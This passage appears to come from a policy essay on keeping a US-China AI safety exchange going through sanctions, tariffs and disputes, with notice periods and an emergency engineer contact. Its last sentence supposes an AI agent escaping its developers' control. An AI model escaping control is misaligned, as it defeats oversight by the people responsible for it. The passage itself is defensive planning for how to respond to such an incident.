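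If Washington put ByteDance on the Entity List, or China introduced a new rule on data or software flaws, the group could limit itself to published material and continue. A visit to Taiwan, a round of tariffs or a disputed test score should not end the exchange unless a government orders it.

The maritime agreement requires three months' notice to end it, and a similar rule would suit the regular meetings. The companies could stop sharing test results the same day notice is given. The emergency contact between named engineers should end last, because two companies that have just fallen out may still need to tell each other that an agent has escaped.
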